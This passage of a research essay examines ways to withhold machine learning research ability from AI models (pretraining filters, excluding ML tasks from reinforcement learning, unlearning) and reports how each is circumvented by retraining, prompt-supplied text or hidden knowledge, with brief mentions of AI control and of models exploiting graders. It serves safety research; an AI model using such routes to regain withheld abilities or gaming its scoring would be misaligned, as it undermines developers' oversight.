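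When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also reduces performance in the retain domain, though less so for larger models. Labels for machine learning would probably contain more errors than labels for medicine, because even experts would disagree about which lines of a numerical program count as machine learning.

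### Retraining a filtered model and giving it the facts

Anyone with a model's weights can try to restore the filtered knowledge through further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models on 305 million tokens from papers about biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

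This is strong resistance by the standards of the field, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or about 0.2% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours used to train each model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run the first hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing power. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That obstacle hardly exists for machine learning, since anyone can download papers, textbooks and working training code for free.

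In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that one kind of recovery takes much less text. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters after removing the documents that were most medical, which made up 20% of the tokens in the corpus. About 100,000 tokens of medical papers, or ten papers at 10,000 tokens each, were enough for it to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining raised the requirement about twentyfold.

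Ten papers are too few to learn medicine from. The model presumably picked up the style and stock phrases of medical writing long before it learned many facts, while O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. This probably explains much of the large gap between the two results, though the models and filters also differed. For machine learning, a better measure would be how much retraining the model needs before it can run a working experiment. That amount could fall anywhere between the two results.

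Getting around filtering may not require retraining. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, stopped models from using the abstract. No defense the researchers tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

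This result is limited evidence about research ability because the team asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. It shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a paragraph. Planning an experiment after reading fifty unfamiliar papers is much harder, and nobody seems to have tested whether a model can do that in a field its developer removed from pretraining.

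### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards against weapons

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has explained publicly why the company decided that filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on the model's abilities, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that more research could have improved those results, but that making a model truly unhelpful for weapons work would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make it much less useful to scientists. He acknowledged that filtering's main advantage is that people can't extract knowledge a model doesn't have, even if they jailbreak it or steal its weights.

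Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to look things up. Anthropic also tried filtering data that teaches this kind of research, but Wei said the filtering did not give enough assurance. The company prefers separate classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, partly because it can update them quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining and filtering work on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, welcomed the account but asked for more evidence. O'Brien wanted to know how much harmless knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, whether Anthropic used a simple keyword list or something more elaborate, and whether its tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.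 Finally, O'Brien asked about replacement text, because replacing the filtered text with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge in O'Brien's own experiments.

Wei's account is hard to weigh without those answers. Anthropic has more experience with capable models than any academic group, and its judgement is consistent with the small effect that Chen and colleagues measured. But Wei gave no figures, and a better filter might have worked better. The argument about tools doesn't depend on those details, because even if the filter were perfect, the model could still read what it finds using tools.

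The trade-off that troubled Anthropic looks worse for machine learning. Relatively few people need a model that understands how to modify pathogens, and O'Brien has suggested giving vetted specialists a separate model. Far more people use machine learning in ordinary software and data analysis. Anthropic's alternative, classifiers that screen the public's conversations, is also less useful here because, like refusals, it wouldn't slow down research inside the company.

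Wei conceded that the tradeoff could be different for other subjects, such as papers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest, but haven't tested, removing AI research papers that describe effective ways for a model to deceive people or sabotage their work. These are the existing proposals closest to filtering machine learning research, but they aim to make models less able or less inclined to misbehave. A model trained without any of this material could still be an excellent research engineer.

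### What deleting text costs as compute grows

Models also benefit from having more text, so any deletion does some harm. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied this with quality filters, which developers use to discard spam, repetitive pages and bad writing. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Then they trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

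The smallest models did better when trained on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text once they had trained for long enough. Large models even improved when Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order, presumably because it helps a little to know that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear together. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, they estimate that a model trained on an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens would outperform one trained on a standard filtered version once training compute reached around 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 2,000 times less.

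This doesn't transfer directly to withholding. Quality filters remove most of the web, while a machine learning filter might remove about 2% of a corpus, as in the worked example. If loss is proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −0.1, another assumed value, losing 2% of the text would raise loss by only 0.2%, and replacement text could undo part of that increase. But Mohri and colleagues found value even in junk, and papers and well-written code are much better than junk. Deleting a token from them would probably do more harm than deleting an average token, mostly to the model's performance in nearby subjects.

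Their results also suggest that the text a filter misses could be a problem. If large models can learn from shuffled web pages, they may learn a lot from the small amount of machine learning text that remains in the corpus, especially if they see it several times. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became *more* effective as their models grew, but both findings can be true because Rathi and Radford compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one, which improves faster with scale. The filtered model still gets better at medicine in absolute terms.

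At the scale of current frontier models, token filtering would have a much larger effect than document filtering if the measured slowdowns held. With token filtering's 7,000-fold slowdown, a filtered model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would match an unfiltered one trained with 7 × 10²² operations. That is about twice the compute O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models, none of which would be useful as an AI researcher. With document filtering's 30-fold slowdown, the filtered model would match an unfiltered one trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 500 times what O'Brien and colleagues used. But the largest model Rathi and Radford trained used roughly a millionth of frontier compute, and they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a withheld skill from the few examples the filter misses or from material it finds by searching.

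### How closely machine learning resembles these cases

Weapons biology is a small subject with a distinctive vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues represented it with 24,453 papers. They kept a keyword only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled collection of biology papers, which left thousands of names of viruses, cell lines and laboratory methods. Machine learning is a much larger subject. Méndez Isla and colleagues counted 4.9 million publications that name a machine learning technique, about 200 times as many. Some machine learning terms are as distinctive as a virus's name, but much of the field's code consists of words like "loss", "batch", "step" and "weights", which also appear in accounting software and shipping records.

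Ordinary programs contain the methods of machine learning as well as its terms. As with line-fitting, a language model can learn nearly the same thing from a loop that fits a model of river flow to rainfall records as from one that trains a neural network. A token filter could mask the neural network code and keep the river flow code. Rathi and Radford describe a general version of this problem. Their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for text that improves medical ability, and some text that improves this ability may look unrelated to medicine.

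O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, and fails for general tendencies such as using toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes better results for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Machine learning research takes plenty of precise knowledge, such as which settings make a large training run unstable, how much data a model of a given size needs, and which promising ideas have already failed. It also takes general tendencies, such as patience with debugging and care in designing experiments, which a model can learn from almost any technical subject.

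Computer security may be a closer comparison to machine learning research than pathogens are. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work and could also help someone carry out cyberattacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and gives attack and defence in computer security as the example. Machine learning engineering overlaps with ordinary programming at least as much as attack overlaps with defence.

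The results for medicine are more encouraging. Medicine is a large field, mentioned on web pages of all kinds, and it rests on biology, which Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. Their model retained nearly all of its knowledge of biology and still failed the medical exams. By analogy, a model could keep its mathematics and programming and lose much of what the machine learning literature contains. But exams mostly test what a model knows. A model with 1.8 billion parameters also does little reasoning, so it was unlikely to work out the missing material, though a much stronger model might.

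A good filter would most likely produce a model that programs well but lacks knowledge of the machine learning literature. In the earlier project on ordering arithmetic problems, the model could probably still write the code, but it couldn't identify the idea as curriculum learning or recall how earlier attempts turned out. It would therefore be worse at choosing the question and at judging whether a small gain was likely to last. But a laboratory could put the relevant papers in the prompt, and if that works nearly as well as training on them, the filter would achieve little.

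A team could settle part of this by training two models, one of them without machine learning text, and comparing them on engineering tasks with and without a library of papers. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000, so a study of that size is affordable. However, a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the same training would be very poor at research even if no text had been filtered out. Small models could show whether filtering removes facts about machine learning and leaves ordinary coding intact, but measuring the loss of research ability would require a pair of models strong enough to do research in the first place.

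## Leaving machine learning engineering tasks out of reinforcement learning

A model can learn to do research both by reading about it and by doing it. Leaving machine learning tasks out of reinforcement learning is much easier than filtering a pretraining corpus. The developer doesn't have to classify trillions of tokens, and can add the tasks later without repeating pretraining. How much this limits the model depends on whether practice at ordinary programming makes it good at machine learning anyway.

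### A practice task from prompt to reward

An environment for machine learning engineering supplies a dataset, a limited amount of computing time and a program that scores the result. The score might be accuracy on examples the model hasn't seen, or the time it takes to train a network to a set standard. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small environment of this kind, in which the agent has to classify damage to road surfaces in 147 artificial images that imitate photographs from a moving vehicle. The images come in sequences of up to five, and they get blurrier along each sequence.

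The agent is prompted to act as an expert competitor on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, and to write a single Python script that trains a classifier and saves its predictions to a file. In each of up to 20 turns, the agent writes or edits the script, a tool runs it for up to 90 seconds, and the agent receives the output or error message. The agent can also send its predictions to a scoring tool, which compares them with hidden answers, and then keep improving the script. The score averages performance over all the damage classes, so a script that labels every road intact scores poorly even though most of the roads are intact. A score of 0.55 earns a silver medal, and 0.68 earns gold.

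The training program converts the result into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.1 × (share of steps in the required format) + 0.3 (valid predictions) + 0.1 (above the median) + 0.2 (bronze) + 0.2 (silver) + 0.1 (gold)

Suppose the model makes four attempts, all in the required format. The first crashes and produces no predictions, so it earns a reward of 0.1. The second produces valid predictions that pass none of the thresholds and earns 0.4. The third scores 0.60, enough for silver, and earns 0.9. The fourth scores 0.70 and earns the full 1.0. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.37. The training program subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1.36, −0.54, +0.82 and +1.09. It then makes the actions in the third and fourth attempts more likely, and those in the other two less likely. The training program doesn't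 tell the model why the fourth attempt was better, which might be because it sharpened the images first. But over thousands of attempts, actions that tend to raise the score become more common.

The partial credit matters because a group of attempts that all earn the same reward teaches the model nothing. If the reward depends only on success, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, then all *G* attempts have the same outcome with probability

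*q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that with eight attempts this happens 43% of the time when *q* is 10%, and 66% of the time when it is 5%. Zhou and colleagues tried a reward based only on format and winning a gold medal. Their largest model then won medals in 13.6% of unfamiliar competitions, half the rate it reached with partial credit.

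Machine learning tasks are slow to practise on because each attempt involves training a model. Running a script took 196 seconds on average on the real competitions that Zhou and colleagues started from, and 14 seconds on their miniature versions. Speed can also be part of the reward. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Tian and Yang (2026) multiply each script's running time by the reward per second that the best earlier scripts achieved, and subtract the result from the script's reward. If that rate is 0.01, a script that earns 0.80 in ten seconds keeps 0.70, and one that earns 0.85 in a minute keeps only 0.25. Within a fixed time budget, the model they trained this way outperformed one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 19.2% on Kaggle-style tasks and by 85.7% on a task about training a small language model quickly. This method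 teaches a model to use less chip time, which matters in a laboratory where experiments share a limited supply of chips.

### What the practice adds

Several teams have trained small open-weight models on such tasks and tested them on tasks left out of training. Zhou and colleagues had language models turn 60 competitions into 848 miniature ones, including the road task. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used only nine tasks. Its model first imitated 10,000 recorded attempts by another agent, then practised single steps instead of whole attempts. The model lost one point for an error and got nothing for a harmless step such as reading a file. For a successful edit, it got the improvement in the score divided by the gap between the starting script's score and the best human score.

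*MLE-Dojo* (2025) is a collection of machine learning competitions set up for interactive training, and two later projects draw on it. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 134 *MLE-Dojo* tasks and saved every intermediate script, including the ones that crashed, as a starting point for more practice. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary practice with a kind that uses fewer resources, in which a language model predicts how well a script would score. The table gives the result for ordinary practice.

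| Project | Model (parameters) | Practice tasks | Test on other tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 9 | Average improvement on a starting script, 10 tasks | 1.6% | 15.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3 (8 billion) | 848 | Medal rate, 22 competitions | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3 (14 billion) | 848 | Same | 18.2% | 22.7% |
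| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3 (30 billion) | 848 | Same | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| Cai, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 (30 billion) | 134 | Same | 27.3% | 51.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.5 (4 billion) | Part of MLE-Dojo | Average leaderboard percentile, rest of MLE-Dojo | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | Part of MLE-Dojo | Same | 9.6 | 18.8 |

Every model improved, but some of these results are less reliable than others. With 22 competitions, one medal is worth 4.5 points, so the three models that Zhou and colleagues trained won two, one and three more medals than before. In the results of Liu and colleagues, two of the ten tasks account for nearly four fifths of the average improvement, and the median improvement is only 1.8%. Their approach also depended on the imitation stage. When they skipped it and started from a standard chat model, practice raised performance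 by 13% on the tasks the model had practised and lowered it by 12% on the others. The average gain on unfamiliar tasks rose with the number of practice tasks, from about 3% with three to 6% with six and 16% with nine.

Cai, Liu and colleagues, who ran each test three times, report the strongest result. Training raised the share of competitions with a valid submission from 85% to 100%. The untrained model won a medal in 32% of the competitions where it made a valid submission. If its failed competitions were no harder than the rest, making valid submissions in all of them would have raised its medal rate by only about 5 points. The other 19 or so points of the gain came from better solutions. The trained model also needed about 4 steps to reach its first valid submission, down from 18. The training recipe mattered a great deal, since a standard version of the same algorithm gained only 7.6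 points.

Better software around a model can make up for some missing practice. Before practice, Zhou and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model won medals in 18.2% of the competitions in a simple loop and in 27.3% inside AIDE, a program that explores many versions of a script as branches of a tree. After practice, it reached only 22.7% in the simple loop. A laboratory that had excluded machine learning tasks could still build such a program for its staff.

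An exclusion limited to reinforcement learning would leave the same gap as a filter limited to pretraining, because models can learn the same skills from worked examples. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) recorded GPT-5's attempts at machine learning tasks and trained smaller models to imitate the successful ones, without reinforcement learning. On one benchmark of machine learning experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model's normalised score rose from 0.13 to 0.42. On another, three models improved by 6% to 9%.

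### How much ordinary coding practice does

Practice on machine learning clearly helps a small model. For withholding, the more important comparison is with a model that has practised everything *except* machine learning. Let *b* be a model's score on machine learning tasks before reinforcement learning, *g* its score after general practice, and *m* its score after general practice plus machine learning tasks. The exclusion then prevents this share of the improvement:

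(*m* − *g*) ÷ (*m* − *b*)

Suppose a model scores 20 on machine learning engineering tasks before reinforcement learning, 40 after training only on other tasks, and 50 after training that also includes machine learning engineering tasks. Excluding those tasks would prevent a third of the improvement. If training only on other tasks raised the score to 48, the exclusion would prevent only a fifteenth. No one appears to have published all three scores for the same model.

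The closest evidence comes from training models on general software tasks. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI describe SWE-RL, an early project from 2025, as rewarding a model according to how closely its code changes resembled real ones. They used a stricter score to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 changes to existing software and 700 command-line jobs. Hidden tests checked each result, and a software change received no reward if it broke something that had worked before.

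The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, two of which include some machine learning. On Terminal-Bench 3, which has 74 hard tasks in seven fields, its success rate rose from 1.4% to 12.1%. On SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 projects that can take an agent many hours, it went from one success to five. These totals combine machine learning with other work, so the model's gain on the machine learning tasks alone may have been much larger or smaller. Mehta and colleagues describe their training tasks by format, not subject, so some of those tasks may have involved machine learning.

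Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on a benchmark of new software features still passed 86% of the relevant tests. It would forget a requirement, test only the cases its code already handled, break something else, or check its work against an assumption it had never verified. After training, it avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that practice taught it how to finish the work. This is a problem for the exclusion, because someone debugging a training run that finished without an error but didn't improve the model needs the same habits, especially building an independent check.

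Training on tasks even less related to machine learning engineering can also improve coding. Mehta and colleagues describe an earlier project in which their group trained a model on office work, with no software engineering, and its score on a test of repairing real software rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also examines transfer to coding from a mixture of office programs, calendars, file systems and terminals. The evidence for mathematics is less direct. Mehta and colleagues cite a finding that reinforcement learning on mathematics carries over to other fields better than imitating solutions to the same problems, but that doesn't establish how much it would help with training a neural network.

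The results of Cai, Liu and colleagues give some reason to think that general training transfers only partly to machine learning. They started from a version of Qwen3 that its developer had already trained to reason step by step, and practice on machine learning tasks still nearly doubled its medal rate. Specialised practice could therefore still add a lot after general training, at least in a model of that size. It would add less to a frontier model, which has had far more general practice. Excluding machine learning tasks would most likely leave a model about as good at getting training code to run, and somewhat worse at knowing which changes to a method are worth making.

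### Does a skill need its own practice?

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason to expect a larger effect from leaving these tasks out. Reed thinks that AI systems get good at what they have the chance to practise, and cites their uneven abilities as evidence, since models can outscore law graduates on the bar exam but lose at noughts and crosses. Reed also notes that, according to Mechanize, a firm that builds training environments, an engineer may spend a week on an environment that corrects one observed weakness, which would be a strange way to spend money if general skill spread easily.

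Reed adds that text about a task is usually a poor substitute for a record of someone doing it. A model trained on strategy guides for a board game learns to write convincing advice but may lose the game. This implies that a model trained on every machine learning paper could still be a mediocre researcher if it never ran an experiment.

Reed was addressing a different question, whether automated AI research would quickly produce superhuman ability in *other* fields. The essay also makes an exception for coding, because programs are text and the training corpus is full of them. Much of machine learning engineering falls under that exception, though the rest may not. Cai, Saeidi and Behl point out that papers and code repositories preserve final results but leave out the failed experiments and debugging, so the corpus contains much less of a researcher's day-to-day work than of a programmer's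 finished work. Reed's argument is therefore more convincing for interpreting results and deciding what to try next than for writing training code.

Reinforcement learning might also make an existing skill more reliable rather than create a new one. Mehta and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks largely concentrates a model on solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, a developer could skip the training and have the model attempt each task many times. A model that succeeds with probability *q* succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With a 10% chance per attempt, 20 attempts succeed at least once 88% of the time. This approach suits machine learning tasks because the developer can pick the best attempt by its score. However, it requires 20 experiments where a trained model might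 need two, and chips for experiments are scarce.

A capable model might also build its own practice tasks. Reed doubts that this works in most fields, because a model that doesn't understand a task can't judge whether it is improving. Machine learning suits this approach unusually well, since datasets are free to download and a held-out test set provides a score. Cai, Saeidi and Behl asked GPT-5 for 1,000 research topics and had it find a dataset for each, write starter code and a scoring program, and debug the result. This produced 555 working environments without human supervision. GPT-5 never improved on the starting solution in 195 of them, despite up to 256 attempts at each. It could therefore set problems that it could not solve, which a model must be able to do to learn from its own tasks.

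Yang and colleagues went further and removed most of the experiments. They had an untrained copy of the same model predict each script's score, and rewarded the agent based on that prediction. On unfamiliar competitions, training on predictions alone produced about 70% of the gain from training on real experiments, at both model sizes. When they ran real experiments for about a tenth of the groups of attempts and used the results to correct the predictions, the agents did slightly better than those trained entirely on real experiments. This training took less than a third of the computing time (286 chip-hours instead of 883 for the smaller model).

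Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) doubted that models would soon build good environments mostly by themselves. It guessed that a new class of high-quality environments takes human engineers a few days to build, and that models might reliably do work of that length in about three years. The 2026 projects don't fully refute this, because their tasks are modest and similar to one another. A model can also learn to exploit the quirks of a scoring program. Reed notes that on one well-known benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half the software fixes that automatic graders accept. Still, the gains on unfamiliar competitions show that simple home-made tasks can teach real engineering skills.

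The models that built these tasks and predicted these scores were pretrained on data that had not been filtered to remove machine learning. A model pretrained on filtered data would probably write worse tasks and make worse predictions, so excluding practice tasks should work better combined with filtering than alone. A model also does not acquire a skill just by writing practice tasks. Someone has to train the model on them, and a developer that is sincere about the exclusion can refuse to do so.

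### Tasks near the boundary

Excluding tasks, like filtering data, requires a definition of what to exclude. Suppose a model is given the task of speeding up a program that simulates airflow over a wing, and it does so by rewriting the matrix multiplications for a GPU. As with the blur kernel, much of the same skill would speed up a training run. Tuning a database seems less related, but it teaches the model to change one setting, run a test, decide whether a 2% gain is more than noise, and keep or undo the change. Choosing the settings of a training run takes the same skills.

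The third case is a biologist who wants to predict which patients will respond to a drug. A simple regression might be enough, but a neural network might do better, so a good assistant would try both. Most of the tasks that produced the gains in the table are like this. A quarter of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues generated concern healthcare, and 18% concern retail. More than half involve sorting examples into classes. Under the narrow definition, which covers only training frontier language models, a developer could keep nearly all of these tasks.

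The skills taught by other machine learning tasks may also carry over to language models. Cai, Saeidi and Behl trained models on tasks as varied as detecting anomalies in tables and playing matrix games, then tested them on improving the training script of a small language model. The trained models chose better settings on their first attempt and improved the result by about 5%. Excluding only language model tasks would therefore leave in a good deal of relevant practice.

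A workable rule might exclude any task whose score depends on the quality or training speed of a model the agent has trained. That would keep the airflow and database tasks, whose loss would hurt ordinary programming, but remove most of the biologist's tasks, which would disadvantage people who use AI for data analysis. A developer could also train small models on each borderline category, measure how much their machine learning scores rise, and exclude the categories that raise those scores most for the least benefit elsewhere. At a few hundred chip-hours per run, this would take far less compute than testing a pretraining filter.

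### What developers do with their own research

Large companies publish some work of this kind. Zhou and colleagues are at Meta, most of Yang's co-authors are at Amazon, and Cai and Saeidi did their work as interns at Microsoft. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained for machine learning engineering as a step towards recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that withholding is meant to weaken. Neither these papers nor test scores show whether companies train their flagship models on their own research tasks. In the comparison by Cai, Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 won medals in 56% to 61% of the competitions, which could reflect extensive practice on such tasks or strong general ability.

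Money would not be an obstacle, since Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that a leading company could reasonably spend a billion dollars on environments, enough for 100,000 at $10,000 each. A company also has records of its own experiments, which outsiders can't buy. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) suggests how useful such records can be. It draws on more than 2,600 experiments that used over 171,000 chip-hours, or about 66 each, and tests how well language models predict the results of untried changes. Knowledge from earlier experiments made the models much better at ranking these changes, and adding it could help more than switching to a different model.

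Ranking candidate experiments is similar to deciding what to try next, a skill that current models are weak at and that general coding practice probably improves least. A developer who wanted to limit research ability without making the model much less useful to other users might therefore start by keeping its experiment logs, and tasks built from them, out of training. A large laboratory's logs are private and expensive to reproduce, whereas anyone can easily recreate Kaggle-style contests. The laboratory's own staff could still paste the logs into a prompt.

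## Unlearning how AI is built

Unlearning is the only one of the three measures that a company could apply to the models it already runs. It is difficult because a network's knowledge of machine learning is spread across weights that also serve other tasks. For example, the weights that help it write a training loop also help it write any other loop. Most unlearning methods have only hidden the knowledge they were meant to remove.

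### The objective and the main methods

Most methods train the model on two collections of text at once, a forget set and a retain set. For machine learning, these could hold the same kinds of examples that a filter's classifier learns from. The developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*S*(*θ*, forget set) + *λ* × *K*(*θ*, retain set)

*S* is the suppression term, which is large while the model still performs well on the forget set. *K* is the retention term, which grows as the model performs worse on the retain set. *λ* sets the balance between the two. A high *λ* protects ordinary coding but leaves more machine learning knowledge accessible, and a low *λ* does the opposite.

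In the simplest version, both terms use the ordinary training loss, with the sign reversed for the forget set:

−loss(forget set) + *λ* × loss(retain set)

Suppose a model is given the text "we trained the network with the Adam" and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "optimiser" as the next word. The loss on that word is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If unlearning lowers the probability to 0.001, the loss rises to 6.9. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient ascent moves them in the opposite direction, and researchers call ascent on the forget set combined with descent on the retain set "gradient difference".

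Gradient ascent is easy to implement but can easily go too far. Because the loss can rise without limit, the suppression term still rewards further damage long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* notes that the reversed gradient also disrupts unrelated knowledge. Gentler variants include negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability of the unwanted text relative to the original model, and methods that teach the model to answer "I don't know". Another option is to train a copy of the model on the forget set and subtract the resulting change in weights from the original.

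A second family scrambles the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it reads. The best-known example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which researchers introduced in 2024 with the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. Let *h*(*x*) be the representation of a text *x* partway through the network, *h*₀(*x*) the same quantity in the original model, and *n* a fixed vector of random noise. RMU minimises

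‖*h*(forget text) − *n*‖² + *α* × ‖*h*(retain text) − *h*₀(retain text)‖²

where *α* plays the role of *λ*. Forget-domain text turns into noise midway through the network, so the later layers have little to work with, and other text passes through almost unchanged. This does less harm to general performance than plain gradient ascent. But *Open Problems* cites evidence that much of the effect comes from noise that the model adds when it detects a harmful context, in which case the knowledge may still be there behind the noise.

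The third family of methods must be planned before pretraining. A developer reserves a small part of the network, steers knowledge of the forget domain into it during training, and deletes that part after training.

### Testing whether facts leave the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to test whether unlearning removes information from a model or only hides it. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning have zero mutual information with it. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should look the same as they would have if the true answer had been 1949.

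Nobody can calculate that quantity for a large model, so they approximated it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Train it again on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another. If accuracy on the held-out facts rises, the model must have kept them. The result is a ratio:

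recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

The test used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, and covered dates, general exam questions and a cleaned-up version of WMDP. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each set to a strength that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. Retraining on 628 of the unlearned facts recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on the other 157.

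That figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on a test with four options per question, retraining would have recovered about 81% of its performance above chance. Even so, the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge they were meant to remove.

Deeb and Roger found one exception. They also taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it forget them, and retraining on some of the birthdays did not bring back the others. Knowledge from a brief extra stage of training seems easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Much later work uses benchmarks that teach a model fictional facts, and these may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

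These results cover methods from 2024, and some later methods, mainly those that intervene during pretraining, hold up much better. The test would suit isolated facts about machine learning, such as the batch size in a particular paper. It suits the rest of the field less well, because a model that relearns three optimisers might work out a fourth, and a recovered score would not prove that the fourth was still in its weights. An experimenter would need to put a model that had never seen the material through the same retraining for comparison.

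### Removing research findings and outdated code

Two studies from 2026 are more relevant to withholding, since both tried to remove technical knowledge that includes machine learning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) targets individual findings published in scientific papers. Its computer science collection has 170 claims from 76 papers. One is the machine learning finding that fine-tuning a multilingual model on English job titles makes it better at ranking skills in English and worse in other languages.

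They wrote eight questions about each claim and split them into two sets that asked about it in different ways. They made a model unlearn one set and checked whether it could still answer the other. They also tested claims from papers the original papers cited, and background details from the original papers. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after gradient difference.

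| Model | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from cited papers | Background from the same papers | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (7 billion), before | 94.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 83.5 | 58.8 |
| OLMo 3, after | 58.2 | 88.2 | 84.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), before | 77.6 | 93.7 | 86.0 | 83.3 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3, after | 37.9 | 88.8 | 65.5 | 73.2 | 60.9 |

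Both models got much worse at the questions used for unlearning but could still answer nearly all the others. Their scores fell more on related knowledge than on reworded versions of the unlearning questions. Llama 3 lost about 5 points on the reworded questions and over 20 on questions about the cited papers, which it was supposed to remember.

Forgetting did carry over to reworded questions in some runs, but the model also lost much other knowledge. On a medical collection, negative preference optimisation with a retention term cut Llama 3's score from 72% to 27% on the targeted questions and from 56% to 15% on the other questions. Its general knowledge score fell from 65% to 47%.

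Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress the surface form of a claim. That is probably right, but some of these claims are also easy to guess. Anyone familiar with fine-tuning would expect English-only training to hurt other languages. A model could therefore lose all memory of the paper and still answer correctly.

The other study had more success with a narrower target. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to stop coding models from using outdated programming interfaces, the named functions a program uses to call a library. For example, PyTorch now recommends torch.linalg.norm instead of torch.norm for computing the length of a vector. The study began with 145 such replacements in eight Python libraries, including the machine learning libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn.

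They gave unfinished functions from real programs to three coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, and sampled five completions of each. They kept the cases where a model used the old function at least once, then used half of them for unlearning and held back the other half. For the retain set, they used the model's own completions that avoided the old function. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The first two columns cover the held-back cases, and HumanEval is a standard test of writing short programs.

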